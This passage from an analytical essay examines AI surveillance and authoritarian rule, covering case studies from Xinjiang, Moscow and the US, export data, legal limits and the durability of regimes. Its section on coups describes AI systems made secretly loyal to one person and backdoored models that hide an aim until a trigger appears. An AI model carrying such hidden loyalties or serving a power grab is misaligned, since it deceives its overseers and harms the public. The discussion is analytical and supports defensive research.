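Studies that asked people about their behaviour also found some self-censorship. In late 2013, the writers' organisation PEN surveyed about 520 American writers, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. In Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment *Under Surveillance* (2016), people who read a reminder about government monitoring were less willing to post an opinion if they thought most others disagreed.

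These people lived in democracies and faced little risk of punishment, so the effects could be much larger in a dictatorship. However, reading fewer articles about car bombs is a much smaller change than giving up political opposition. People who can vote, sue and publish can also respond to surveillance by limiting it. The disclosures provoked open opposition to surveillance, and in 2015 the US Congress restricted the NSA's collection of telephone records.

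### Sales of surveillance AI to other countries

Governments that cannot build these systems can import them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Among the hundred largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

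China was more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to strong democracies with similar economies. The difference was about 22 percentage points after Beraja and colleagues controlled for China's exports of other advanced technology, which showed no such pattern. American sales of surveillance AI didn't show it either. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced limits on such sales, but the results for China were similar in the years before those announcements.

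In autocracies and weak democracies, a one standard deviation rise in unrest made a purchase of Chinese AI 7–10 percentage points more likely in the same year. Purchases did not rise in the years before unrest, and strong democracies did not respond this way. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. These governments therefore seem to want the technology for political control, although it can also be used to find stolen cars.

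It is less clear that the purchases work. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not say that the technology caused the decline. A government that has decided to increase its control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. AI purchases from the United States were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline.

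Among these countries, only 1 of the 21 that had bought more AI than most during periods of unrest later became a full democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had bought less. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### From fewer protests to a lasting regime

Apart from that small comparison, these studies measure what happens in particular places over a few months or years, which may be a poor guide to whether a government survives. Comparisons between Chinese cities miss any effect that is the same everywhere. They would understate the effect of surveillance if news of arrests in Beijing frightened people across the country, and overstate it if organisers moved their protest to a less closely watched city.

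The unrest these studies count is also mostly small. A government can survive thousands of disputes over wages and land, and preventing a quarter of them may do little for its security. It could even harm a government that relies on such disputes to learn what is making people angry. A protest that spreads to many cities at once or a split within the ruling group threatens a dictatorship more, but either may happen too rarely for these methods to detect. The Stasi kept open protest rare in East Germany for decades, yet Erich Honecker, the country's leader, lost power nine days after the Leipzig march of October 1989.

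## Case studies of AI systems that states already use

Research on protest in Chinese cities measures surveillance by counting contracts and cameras, which shows little about what the police do with the equipment or who could stop them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines both questions for six AI systems in six countries. It treats authoritarianism as a set of practices, such as intimidating opponents or weakening oversight, that any government can adopt.

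### How the six systems compare

| System | Country | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads licence plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passers-by with police watch lists |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Picked out welfare applications in Amsterdam for investigation |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommended people in Gaza as military targets |
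| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China | Flags people in the Xinjiang region for police attention |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

Sania and colleagues studied systems that use AI for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. They chose systems that operate under different kinds of government and have enough public documentation in English. They followed each one through ten stages, from the first idea to its present state, and noted features that help a government coerce people or escape oversight.

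In these cases, governments often merge data from many sources, use civilian records for policing, and exempt the police from privacy rules. Users also often ignore safeguards. The Israeli military says that analysts check each target Lavender recommends. But investigative reports describe analysts who spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, even though about 10% of the identifications were wrong. Flock requires officers to enter a reason for each search, but many enter reasons too vague to audit.

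Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ strongly between democracies and autocracies, and found that they did not. But they looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work, so they could have missed an important difference. The study also has no comparison group of harmless systems, so it cannot show that a feature causes repression. Tax offices, for example, also merge databases. Nor does the study measure effects, so a system that has led to ten arrests can look much like one that has led to a million.

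The cases suggest that the type of government matters. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after testing showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and did worse than the existing process. It is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, also notes that the Chinese and Russian systems were the ones that controlled information and punished people in advance, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the United States and Israel. None of these practices required very capable AI, which is the study's most useful finding for the Big Brother scenario.

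### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The government began a campaign of mass detention there in late 2016, and credible estimates put the number of people in its "political education" camps at up to one million. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the most detailed account of the software involved, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The organisation obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the IJOP, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it.

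The IJOP receives data from street cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and records of parcels, electricity and petrol. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. The system links this information to the person's national identity number and sends officials alerts about people to investigate. Using more electricity than normal, carrying a phone registered in another name, or leaving one's home district without permission can trigger an alert. The IJOP app also treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

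Some of the cameras use AI to recognise faces, but much of the system's analysis seems to be based on simple rules. If the driver of a car is not its registered owner, for example, the app prompts an official to investigate the driver. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may do more than apply such rules.

Local officials and police then decide whom to detain, without going through a court. According to a leaked bulletin from June 2017, described in the Irish Times' *China Cables*, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week, or roughly one resident in 400. Officials detained two thirds of them almost immediately, sending 15,683 to camps and placing 706 in criminal detention. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the journalists'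 consortium that published them.

Another leaked file lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and the reasons for detaining them. Human Rights Watch (2020) checked it against relatives' accounts and official records and found that the authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in only about 10% of cases. Even in those, they did not accuse anyone of violence. The reason listed for one woman was that she had received four calls from a foreign number, which was her sister's. Reasons listed for others included being young and having travelled to another city years earlier. Given the base-rate problem, we should expect most flags to be wrong, but the authorities in Xinjiang still detained people because of them.

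The system did not save much labour. The Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, one for every 65 Turkic Muslims. This is close to the Stasi's ratio of one for every 57 East Germans, though the comparison is rough because the officials had other duties and the figure leaves out the police. Many of the officials could not keep up. One told Human Rights Watch that officials asked leading questions and filled in the app without checking the answers. The official also said that local arrest quotas led them to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. Much of the repression therefore came from orders that would have caused mass arrests even without software. Current language models could do much of the cross-checking and form-filling that exhausted these officials.

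The IJOP helped the authorities control people without keeping everyone at home. Under Mao Zedong, the police could detain anyone who left their registered area. Human Rights Watch argues that the IJOP restores much of that control in a graded form, letting some people travel to work while checkpoints stop others. The system also made it easier for the state to extract Uyghurs' labour. Officials in one county used it to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for transfer to factories, often under coercive conditions.

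Officials hold nearly all the control in this case. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the IJOP, while private firms provided components such as face matching. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found that American firms had largely designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years, and that their technology made the detention campaign possible. That finding goes further than the evidence about the IJOP, which a Chinese company built, but American software did influence policing in Xinjiang. According to The Denver Gazette, Landasoft, a former IBM agent, copied IBM's i2 analysis software and used it as the basis for a platform that marked hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. IBM says it ended relations with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police.

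The purchases have continued. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) studied procurement in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, using more than 300,000 records according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Police bureaus were the main buyers, and China's three largest telecommunications companies, all state-owned, were prominent suppliers. Elsewhere in China, control has been looser. *State of Surveillance* (ChinaFile, 2020) reviewed 76,000 procurement notices from across the country and judged the coordination of the equipment "partial at best".

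Nobody knows how much the IJOP reduced opposition or violence. The government says its campaign ended terrorist attacks in Xinjiang, but the software's effect can't be separated from that of the mass detention, new police stations and home visits under way at the same time.

### Moscow's facial recognition network

Moscow's metro uses facial recognition for both payment and surveillance. Face Pay, which is optional, lets passengers pay by showing their face at the gate. Sfera scans for people on watch lists, and passengers cannot opt out of it. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes Sfera as a separate surveillance system run by the city's transport department, although Sania and colleagues call it a payment system.

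In 2017 Moscow had 160,000 cameras, of which just over 3,000 were connected to facial recognition. By 2024 it had about 230,000, with a third connected, according to *Surveillance of the population*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The number of connected cameras had grown roughly 25-fold in seven years. The software compares faces with a watch list, which the police can add to from many sources. IPI, a press freedom organisation, reported that the facial recognition system Sfera had recognised a journalist from a picture on a news outlet's Telegram channel, and that the officers who stopped him did not know why he was on the list.

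At first the police mainly used the cameras to find people after a protest. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia’s surveillance machine* (2024) cites a count of 454 protesters whom police detained in one crackdown after facial recognition captured their images. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the police also began detaining people before they could protest. The Russian monitoring group OVD-Info counted at least 141 such detentions in 2022.

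Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* describes the case of Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in a Moscow square with an anti-war poster. Just over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest. They detained him again that evening, and again in June, August and September. Reuters interviewed 29 people with similar experiences. The police usually reached them within seconds or minutes, held them for between 10 minutes and 18 hours, and charged none of them. At least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement that they had been warned.

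In a city of about 13 million, 141 people is a tiny number, which fits the Chinese evidence that surveillance works by stopping a few likely organisers early. The figure does not measure how many protests the cameras prevented. Russia also introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its army, which would have deterred many people even without the cameras. The network is also used for ordinary policing, and Human Rights Watch's *Russia* reports the city's claim that the metro system detected 221 wanted criminal suspects in a single month.

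In 2022 the authorities also used the metro cameras to find men who had not answered the military draft. Human Rights Watch (2022) describes a woman whom the system misidentified as a draftee, based on a photograph the police had taken after an anti-war protest. The police released her but charged her with discrediting the army because of a "no to war" tattoo on her palm.

Russian officials decide whom to look for, and the companies that write the facial recognition software have little independence from them. The state defence company Rostec has owned part of one supplier, NtechLab, since 2018. Another, VisionLabs, belongs to the mobile operator MTS, part of a group founded by the billionaire Vladimir Yevtushenkov. He is unlikely to refuse the police, because in 2014 the authorities put him under house arrest for three months while the state took over his oil company, Bashneft.

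However, the officials' staff can weaken their control by selling the data. Bacchi reports that a volunteer for a digital rights group paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) for a month's records of where Moscow's cameras had filmed her, and received a list of addresses two days later. Such leaks can also expose the security services. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat used leaked phone and travel records to identify the officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned.

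VSquare reports that NtechLab's system operated in 60 Russian regions in 2023, up from 5 in 2021. It also reports that a leaked Kremlin budget allotted at least 11.2 billion roubles (€111 million, or less than one euro per Russian) to developing a national video system in 2024–2026.

### Purchased data and licence-plate cameras in the United States

American agencies can get a great deal of information without operating any sensors. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, and data brokers combine and sell these records. The records usually carry a device number instead of a name, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every working day at another can usually be traced to one person.

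In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies believe the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, was buying a tool that uses location data from hundreds of millions of phones.

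Flock's licence-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, according to Sania and colleagues. They record each passing vehicle, and an officer can enter a plate number to see where it was recorded, including in other states if the cameras' owners there share their data. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later examined the logs of 12 million searches and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests.

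AI helps to combine these sources. In January 2026, 404 Media described ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for ICE. It shows potential deportation targets on a map, provides a file on each person, and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. ICE agents then choose where to go. An address that a family gave to get medical care can therefore help immigration officers find them. Sania and colleagues found the same use of civilian records in Xinjiang and Moscow.

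Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines a future in which federal agents match protesters' anonymous accounts to purchased data, send AI-run fake users into their group chats, and arrest the organisers as they arrive. Ball argues that the technology for all of this exists and that only policy and budgets stand in the way. He is right about most of the technology, but the policy barriers include courts, juries and elections. The documented American cases consist mainly of searches and immigration arrests. Search logs record who looked for whom, but nobody has published a reliable count of arrests that depended on purchased data, or shown that using such data has reduced protest.

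Private companies have more control in the United States than in China or Russia. Flock's customers, which include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as the police, own their recordings. Sania and colleagues argue that this fragmented ownership makes abuse harder to prevent, because each party can blame another and private owners face weaker rules. But it has also obstructed the federal government. In August 2025, after an audit in Illinois found that federal border officers had searched the state's data, Flock paused its trial programmes with federal agencies. Some cities ended their contracts. A president who wanted to control the whole network would have to win over or override thousands of owners, though a single national search tool makes that easier.

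### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

There is good evidence that Chinese officials or their contractors are trying to use language models, but much less evidence about the results. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for training a language model to find sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extort money from business owners. A keyword filter would miss many such posts.

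In a February 2025 report on misuse of its models, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users wanted help with the code for a tool that would report on protests against China in Western countries. Its October report described a user who wanted help planning a warning system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) covers a similar disclosure from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation that was aligned with the Chinese government and had been using Claude since December 2025. These reports describe what the users wanted to build but don't show whether the police ever used it.

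Vendors' claims are weaker evidence. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Beijing trade fair where companies offered cameras that supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A camera can estimate a pulse from slight changes in skin colour, but there is no good evidence that it can read motives.

A Chinese law that took effect in the summer of 2026 forbids parents to teach their children ideas that are "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. This would be a future use of AI, plausible for online messages but much less so for what parents say at home.

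### China's social credit system

The Chinese state does not calculate a single score for every citizen from their purchases, friends and opinions, though many accounts of AI and dictatorship say it does. Sania and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that the social credit system collects large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring". People have conflated three different things under the name "social credit".

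The national scheme, which the government outlined in 2014, mainly lets agencies share records of broken laws and unpaid debts, and much of it concerns companies. Its best-known part is a blacklist of people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually an order to pay money. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. By the end of 2018, the blacklist had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, and many people were blocked more than once. This is a severe penalty for debt, but a court puts people on the list for a specific reason, and the process needs little or no AI.

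Local pilots of China's social credit system come closer to its popular image. In Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points, gained points for volunteering and lost them for offences such as traffic violations. High scorers got benefits such as cheaper heating. Officials recorded much of the information by hand, and other cities used different rules or had no score at all. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities to impose penalties only where a law or regulation allowed them.

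The third source of confusion is Sesame Credit, a private score from Jack Ma's company Ant. Users opted in, and a high score gave them benefits such as renting a bicycle without a deposit. Here too, the state decided how much power a private owner could have. The central bank considered letting Ant and seven other companies run personal credit agencies but did not license any of them individually.

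The Aksu list shows how separate social credit was from political repression. Human Rights Watch compared nearly 200 detainees' identity numbers with the court blacklist and found only two matches. The police had chosen their targets from other records. Correcting the myth about social credit therefore does little to make the Chinese state seem less intrusive, because the more dangerous systems belong to the police and can work without giving anyone a score.

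### What legal limits have stopped

Several democracies have restricted these practices, and the gaps in their laws are often as important as the bans.

| Limit | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | Police taking long location histories from phone companies without a warrant | Buying similar data from brokers |
| Montana's data law (2025) | State and local officials buying data that would otherwise require a warrant | Purchases by federal agencies |
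| California's licence-plate law (2015) | Lawful sharing of plate records with federal and out-of-state agencies | Unlawful sharing, which is hard to detect |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law, through a 2022 settlement | The face-search company Clearview AI selling its database to most private companies, and to Illinois police for five years | Sales to federal agencies and to police in other states |
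| The EU's AI Act (bans in force since February 2025) | Social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places | Searches of recorded video, listed exceptions and national security |

A law can also fail because officials ignore it. CalMatters reported that police in Southern California broke the state's licence-plate law more than 100 times in one month of 2025 by searching records on behalf of federal agents. The searches came to light because California's agencies had to keep logs and release them, a requirement with no equivalent in Russia or China.

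The AI Act bans social scoring, which it defines as rating people on their behaviour or personal traits over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A city that denied a family a nursery place because of a parent's parking fines would break the ban, which applies to private companies as well as governments. The ban would probably cover penalties under a scheme like Rongcheng's, but a list of people who defy court orders is a harder case, because the penalty follows from a specific offence.

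Police in the EU may still use live facial recognition to look for victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can apply for approval afterwards. Using facial recognition on recorded video is not banned, so police could film a demonstration and identify people later, subject to other rules. Moscow's police found many protesters this way in 2021.

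In March 2025, soon after the AI Act's ban took effect, Hungary's parliament prohibited the Budapest Pride march and allowed the police to use facial recognition to find and fine people who attended. Legal experts said that this broke the Act, but the law stayed in force. More than 100,000 people marched in June, and the police then announced that they would not fine them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the Act did, because fining 100,000 people is much more expensive and unpopular than fining a few hundred, even if software has identified them all.

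Courts have the least effect on governments that do not accept their authority. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolai Glukhin, a lone protester whom police found in the Moscow metro. Russia never admitted using facial recognition to find him, so the court inferred this from the circumstances, relying partly on a report by OVD-Info. The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had already expelled Russia. After Navalny's funeral in March 2024, Russian police detained people whom they had reportedly identified from video.

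### When companies refuse

AI companies can set limits on how states use their systems, and the largest dispute over such limits began in early 2026. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's models under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but it demanded permission for all lawful uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. One of his reasons was that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which he wrote AI could assemble into a complete picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have prevented this kind of surveillance.

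In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company while the case was pending. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. After public criticism, it added a clause to the agreement prohibiting intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

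Anthropic lost government business over its refusal but survived, and nine months later it held the largest share sale on record. Jack Ma lost control of his company after a single critical speech. American owners are clearly more independent of the state than Chinese or Russian ones, at least while courts can block the government's reprisals. That independence protects the public only when the owners choose to use it well. A few executives decided which kinds of surveillance their models would support, and they could change the terms without asking voters.

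A supplier's refusal to sell also works only if the customer cannot buy elsewhere. Thermo Fisher, an American laboratory supplier, said in 2019 that it would stop selling DNA sequencers in Xinjiang, and Nvidia and Intel say they halted shipments to Russia in March 2022. These decisions may have raised costs and caused delays, but neither China nor Russia gave up its surveillance. Kondi found that Hikvision and Uniview, two camera makers under American sanctions, were still major suppliers to the Chinese police, and that China's growing domestic industry increasingly limits the effect of sanctions.

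Software is harder to withhold than machines, as IBM's experience with Landasoft shows. In February 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese protest-monitoring tool whose developers had used ChatGPT to fix its code. The tool itself appeared to run on one of Meta's open-weight models rather than on ChatGPT, and Meta could not withdraw the model.

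## Regime records and expert forecasts on how long such rule could last

The surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Moscow are only about a decade old, too young to show whether AI can keep a government in power for generations. The record of how other autocracies ended is much longer, and anyone who expects AI-backed rule to be permanent has to explain how it would survive what brought those autocracies down.

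### How autocrats lose power

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examines autocrats who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. The cause was clear for 303 of them.

| What removed the ruler | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the regime | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
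| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal of a leader by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers took part, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

Mass protests have become a greater threat to autocrats since the Cold War. According to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), 44 autocracies fell between 2000 and 2017. Elections removed 19 of them, often after protests, and protests removed another ten. Coups accounted for about 9% of the falls, compared with a third in 1946–2000.

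Rulers who survive their early years tend to stay in power. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at autocrats since the Cold War, other than monarchs, who had ruled for at least twenty years. Of these, 31% died in office, 24% were removed by revolts, and only 10% were removed by coups. After two decades in power, most had got rid of any colleague strong enough to replace them.

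Removing a ruler often leaves the regime in place. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the group its leaders come from and the rules for choosing them, and identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell were followed by another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. People can therefore live under minority rule for a century without any one regime lasting that long.

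### Autocracies that use digital repression

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright tested whether technology already helps autocracies survive. They scored autocracies from 2001 to 2017 using country experts' ratings of six practices, including internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. A score one unit higher, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a third from the average of 3.7%.

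A reduction of that size is a long way from permanent rule. If the risk stayed the same every year, regimes would last as follows:

| Yearly risk of collapse | Time until half the regimes have fallen | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the average) | 18 years | 2% |
| 2.4% (one unit more digital repression) | 29 years | 9% |
| 0.07% | About 1,000 years | 93% |

For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk about one fiftieth of the average.

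The technology may not have caused even the reduction of a third. When Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, more digital repression made almost no difference to its risk of collapse. The difference between regimes was also not statistically significant under two other standard methods. The data contain only 41 collapses, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a secure government has the time and money to build a censorship system. Another problem is that experts may rate a year with its outcome in mind. Tunisia's ratings for digital repression fell sharply in 2011, the year protesters overthrew Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. Frantz and colleagues reduced this problem by using the previous year's ratings to predict collapse, but an expert who knows that a government survived may still remember its control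 as tighter than it was.

Ben Ali's government had one of the highest average scores for digital repression in the data, but it fell after about four weeks of protest. Belarus had a low score, yet its government survived enormous protests in 2020, mainly through arrests and beatings.

The evidence on protest is stronger. When a regime's score rose by one unit, the chance of at least one protest in a year fell by 4–6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Torture and political killings increased, which suggests that governments use digital tools to choose targets for violence rather than to replace it. This fits Xu's finding that China's police made more political arrests after they got better information.

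Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also report that the typical autocracy lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 since. They credit technology with part of the increase. Another likely reason is that military regimes became much less common from the 1980s onwards, while monarchies did not. In Geddes and colleagues' data, about 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies, so this shift would have raised the average even without the internet.

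All these data predate language models and measure censorship more than AI, so they are weak evidence about what a government could do with automated police. The case for lasting rule therefore depends mostly on arguments about how AI would deal with each threat.

### Coups and machines that obey one person

Insiders have removed more autocrats than anyone else, so a permanent ruler would have to stop depending on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers, officials and workers, and how the ruler could eventually do without even close allies.

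Forethought is mainly concerned with how someone could seize power in the first place, including in a democracy. A head of state might openly demand military robots that obey the presidency. If their developers train them to follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict, some robots might carry out an illegal order. The president would not need to control the whole army, because historically a few battalions have been enough for a coup if other forces stayed out of the way.

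A company executive could take a more hidden route by replacing staff with obedient AI systems, then ordering those systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would train its successors in the same way, and some of them would end up running weapons for a government that believes it controls them. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a harmful aim until a particular signal appears. Loyalties are much harder to hide in systems that several organisations test, and Forethought recommends such tests, along with buying military AI from more than one supplier.

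Forethought's scenario requires AI that is better than top experts at tasks such as weapons design and hacking, and armed forces that have handed over much of their work to it. AI has advanced quickly since Forethought published the report in April 2025, so the military handover may now be the slower condition to meet. Armies buy equipment over many years, and officers have reason to resist machines designed to replace them.

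Those officers might also keep the change from being peaceful. In Svolik's theory, a dictator's allies can stop the dictator from taking all the power only by threatening a coup, and nobody outside the group can enforce a promise to share it. Allies who saw that AI was about to replace them would have a strong reason to stage a coup while soldiers still obeyed them. AI might therefore make coups more likely for a time before making them nearly impossible.

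Machines also create a new way to carry out a coup. To turn an army of 100,000 soldiers, a plotter has to win over many of them, and any one may report the plot. If the army is made up of robots that obey whoever holds a certain digital key, the plotter only has to steal the key or change the software that checks it. The ruler could make this harder by dividing access among several engineers and having other AI systems watch them.

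### Owners and graduates as rivals

In the owners' version of the scenario, a small class of very rich people rules together. The inequality economist Branko Milanovic, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, doubts that they would always act together. He expects AI to create a large group of people with no prospect of work. Payments might keep these people alive but not content, and an ambitious "techno-lord" could lead them against the other owners. Milanovic cites as precedents the fall of the Roman republic and the struggles between Russian oligarchs after communism.

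Both precedents support the claim that the rich fight among themselves, but neither ended well for the majority. Augustus won the Roman civil wars and became the first emperor, and Putin ended the oligarchs' independence. Conflict between owners could make minority rule less stable but still leave one person with more power than before.

Turchin expects the challenge to come from people who narrowly missed joining the elite. He argues that popular anger leads to revolution only when "counter-elites", educated people shut out of power, organise it. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 per thousand in 2010, and Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He fears that this would leave many ambitious graduates with large debts and nothing to lose.

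People who think AI could secure a regime can reasonably reply that unemployed lawyers would need to recruit and communicate, and the Chinese and Russian evidence suggests that AI surveillance is best at finding organisers early. But Turchin is writing about roughly the next decade, when surveillance will be incomplete and governments will still rely on human police. His argument is stronger as a warning of unrest before such a regime is established than as a reason to think the regime could not last. Once it is established, a rival owner with data centres and security forces would threaten the ruler more than unemployed lawyers would, however many there were.

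### Succession and the preservation of a regime's aims

Autocrats dislike naming a successor, because the successor may try to take power early. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up Kazakhstan's presidency in 2019 but kept power as head of its security council. During protests in January 2022, his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, forced him out and arrested some of his allies. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he appeared to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

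*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) lists succession, outside competition and internal resistance among the problems that have limited how long totalitarian regimes last. But a ruler's death rarely brings down an autocracy, because officials usually have more to lose from a fight than from accepting a new leader. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports on a study by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor of all 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still in place through the following year. The political science site Good Authority adds that 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or similar institution.

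A leader's death can still change how a regime behaves. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib in 2005 that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that life in China became much more normal after Mao. Both communist parties stayed in power, but their new leaders wanted different things. AI might prevent this kind of change.

Clare, like Clarke and Whittlestone, thinks AI systems could preserve a regime's aims after its founders die. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how this might work. A computer can store an AI system's aims exactly. Many copies in different places could check one another and repair any that had changed, as computers already do with damaged files. If these systems also ran the police and the army, no later generation would have the means to change the regime's aims.

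An instruction can be preserved exactly and still be ambiguous. Suppose a ruling party tells its AI to "protect the leading role of the Party", and two centuries later the Party splits into halves that each claim to be the real one. The AI would have to choose between them, and the founders might have hated its choice. Courts have similar trouble applying old constitutions to things the drafters never imagined. A regime could reduce the problem by storing a detailed simulation of its founders' reasoning for the AI to consult, if the simulation were good enough. But even an AI that misread its founders could keep everyone else out of power, so the problem is a stronger reason to doubt that a particular ideology would survive than to doubt that minority rule could be permanent.

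### Whether AI would tell a ruler the truth

Autocrats make bad decisions partly because people are afraid to give them bad news. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write that long-serving personal rulers surround themselves with "yes men", lose touch with the public and become prone to mistakes. Frantz and colleagues think technology could help these rulers see what is making people angry. China's censors, for example, often leave complaints about local corruption online so that the central government can see which officials are performing badly.

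Farrell, Newman and Wallace, in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), expect AI to make the problem worse. They argue that it can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Suppose the police punish people who complain about food prices. People stop complaining, and a model trained on their messages classifies them as content. The government then lets prices rise further and learns that people are angry only when they riot. Democracies also use biased systems, but journalists, courts and voters can point out the errors.

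The paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* uses a formal model of dictatorship to describe a related trap. Repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but makes the consequences of losing power worse. The ruler therefore starts to choose advisers for loyalty rather than competence, and their bad advice leads to worse decisions.

AI could weaken this trap, because a machine might be both loyal and competent. It could also learn from what people write and from things they cannot easily fake, such as what they buy and how much they travel. But the ruler would still have to want accurate answers. Officials may find it safer to design a system that agrees with the ruler, and a ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news may demand such a system too.

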